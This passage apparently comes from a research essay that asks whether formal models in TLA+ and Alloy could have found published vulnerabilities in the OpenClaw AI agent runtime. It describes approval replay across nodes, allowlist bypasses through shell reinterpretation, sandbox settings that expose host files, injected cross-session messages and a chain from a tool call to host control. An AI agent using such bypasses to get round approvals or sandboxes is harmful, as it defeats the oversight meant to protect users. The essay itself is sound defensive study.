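Several of the missing rules would take only a few steps to model. In OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an unapproved device with the gateway's shared credentials could give itself administrator scopes. In GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (July 2026), chat users could issue device-pairing codes without being the owner or holding any pairing permission. An engineer who writes such a step in TLA+ has to state who may take it, and TLC can then search for a sequence of steps that gives a device unauthorised access.

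The check still depends on an invariant that comes from outside the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) describes a flaw in which the step for approving a new node required only the general "write" scope. It should have required the pairing scope, plus administrator rights for nodes that can execute commands. If an engineer modeling this step copied the condition from the program and wrote no separate rule about who may approve nodes, TLC would report no error. This is a particular danger for models based on existing code.

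Two other flaws are closely related to OpenClaw's published claims. The project claimed that nobody could replay an approval, but OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes approvals that didn't record which node they were for, so an approval meant for one machine could authorise the command on another. A model with a single node can't reproduce this flaw, however many approvals it allows. A model with two nodes could check the invariant that a command runs only on the node named in its approval.

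The limit on waiting requests had a subtler problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026) explains that OpenClaw counted requests per channel when it should have counted them per account. If an owner had several accounts on one channel, requests to one account could fill the list and block newcomers on another. The error was in the requirement itself. The published claim was that the number of requests waiting on a *channel* stays within the limit, which software with this flaw could satisfy. A reachability check that tested whether an account with no requests waiting can always accept one might have exposed the error.

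The flaw in GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) also needs two accounts to appear, because approving a sender on one account admitted that sender to the other. To expose flaws of separation, a model should contain at least two of each thing the design is supposed to keep apart.

Whether a model reveals the remaining three flaws depends on which assumptions the engineer questions. Cyera found that a process with valid credentials could declare itself the owner, and the runtime accepted the declaration. A check for this flaw would pass if the model treated ownership as a fact about each process, but would fail immediately if the model let a process set its own label. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a case where anyone allowed to run commands through the gateway could also change which commands needed approval. They also describe messages from one agent's session that arrived in another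 looking exactly like the user's instructions. To show this last flaw, the model has to record where each message came from, as the Alloy model of the web did for requests.

#### Unsafe orders

OpenClaw had the same flaw as the email agent, but with scripts instead of drafts. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), an approval covered the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, which could change before the command ran. Cyera reports two similar flaws in the sandbox, one for reading files and one for writing them. The runtime checked that a file was in a permitted place and then opened it in a separate operation. The path could lead somewhere else by the time the runtime opened the file.

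OpenClaw's developers modeled this kind of error for the request limit, in a negative model that separates a check from the action that follows it. None of the published claims separates the two steps for the contents of an approved script or for a file path.

#### Mismatched interpretations

GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026) describes an allowlist that could approve a program used only to start another program, without identifying what would run. In OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), the policy check identified one program from a command's text, but the runtime executed another. In GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an approver could see a different command from the one that ran. In a fourth case, from Cyera, the allowlist treated text as harmless, but the shell later inserted secret values into it.

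An abstract model would normally miss all four, because it represents a command as a single value with the same meaning everywhere. An engineer could instead give each command two values, one for how the policy check parses it and one for what the shell does. If the two values can differ freely, TLC immediately finds a case where the check approves a forbidden command. From that counterexample, the team would learn that its whole policy depends on the check and the shell interpreting commands the same way, but not where their interpretations differ.

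Finding the actual disagreements requires testing the real software, for example with random comparisons like those Cedar's developers ran. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute three separate bypasses of the allowlist to the assumption that a program can identify a command from its text alone. They suggest removing much of the problem by running allowlisted programs directly, without a shell to reinterpret the text.

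#### Unsafe settings

OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the software that creates the sandbox, without checking them. Some settings would have given the sandboxed agent access to the host's files or network. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults, not from OpenClaw's own enforcement. The repair added 691 lines and removed 6. Their other example is an option that, in certain network arrangements, skipped authentication of incoming messages from Twilio, a communications service. The documentation had called this option "less secure".

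A model can treat each setting as a value chosen at the start, and TLC then checks every combination. OpenClaw's claims about exposing the gateway to a network without a password can be checked this way. But whoever writes the model has to know what each setting does, and for the sandbox this requires knowledge of Docker that a design document may not contain.

### Flaws that are harder to place

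Thirteen more advisories describe allowlists that identified people by names they could change. In one case, the owner listed a user's permanent identifier, and anyone else on the platform could pass the check by adopting that identifier as their display name. A design model can show this flaw without any detail about text, even though it looks like a mismatch of interpretation. The model needs separate objects for people and names, and a step in which a person changes their name. Researchers used Alloy to find a similar flaw in Android's permission names.

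Before the repair, one of the project's Telegram tests checked that the allowlist accepted a person by username, so the flaw made the test pass. The repair renamed the test and reversed its expected result. A language model that derived invariants from the code and its tests, as Specula's agents do, might well have recorded the flaw as a requirement.

Suwansathit and colleagues combine three gateway advisories, each rated moderate or high on its own, into a complete route from an agent's tool call to control of the host computer. The agent first chooses which server the runtime connects to, the runtime's credentials then reach that server, and the last step changes the approval rules. A model that covered only approvals would leave out the stolen credentials, just as a model of one protocol leaves out what happens at a bridge to another protocol.

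Modeling the runtime's permissions would not have stopped one of the recorded attacks. An attacker disguised a skill, which is an installable file of instructions for the agent, as a finance tool. Its instructions told users that they first had to install another program, which was malicious. The user ran that program outside the runtime, so the command policy did not apply to it. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing and signing skills before anyone installs them.

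### Why the record can't measure prevention

Fourteen of the 20 sampled flaws are missing rules or unsafe orderings, which a model with a few parties and steps can express. This count relies on hindsight. Once an advisory has named two nodes and one approval, the model clearly needs a second node, but an engineer working from the design alone might have included only one. Fourteen is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many of the sampled flaws modeling could have found from the design alone.

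The advisories also can't show how many flaws OpenClaw's models prevented, because they list only the flaws that survived. If a counterexample led a developer to correct the code in January, no advisory would exist. The developers don't describe any bug that the models found in the real program, and in their blog post they credit the improvement in security to other measures, including code scanners, end-to-end tests and a smaller core. The flaws near the modelled claims don't prove that the models were useless either. The replay check may have prevented ordinary reuse on a single node but missed reuse across nodes. Or the model may have handled nodes correctly and the code didn't follow it, which nobody outside the project can determine without the files.

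The number of advisories is a poor measure of safety. OpenClaw calls itself the most-watched AI agent project in the world, and a runtime with fewer advisories may have attracted fewer researchers. There is no similar runtime, with similar attention and no formal models, to compare it with.

A better test is now feasible because *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of the 602 advisories. Engineers who have not read the advisories could model selected parts of OpenClaw from the documentation of that time, while another group does ordinary review for the same number of hours. Each group's findings could then be compared with the flaws that researchers later reported. The modellers would have to choose their own invariants and how many nodes and accounts to include, which are decisions that look easy in hindsight.
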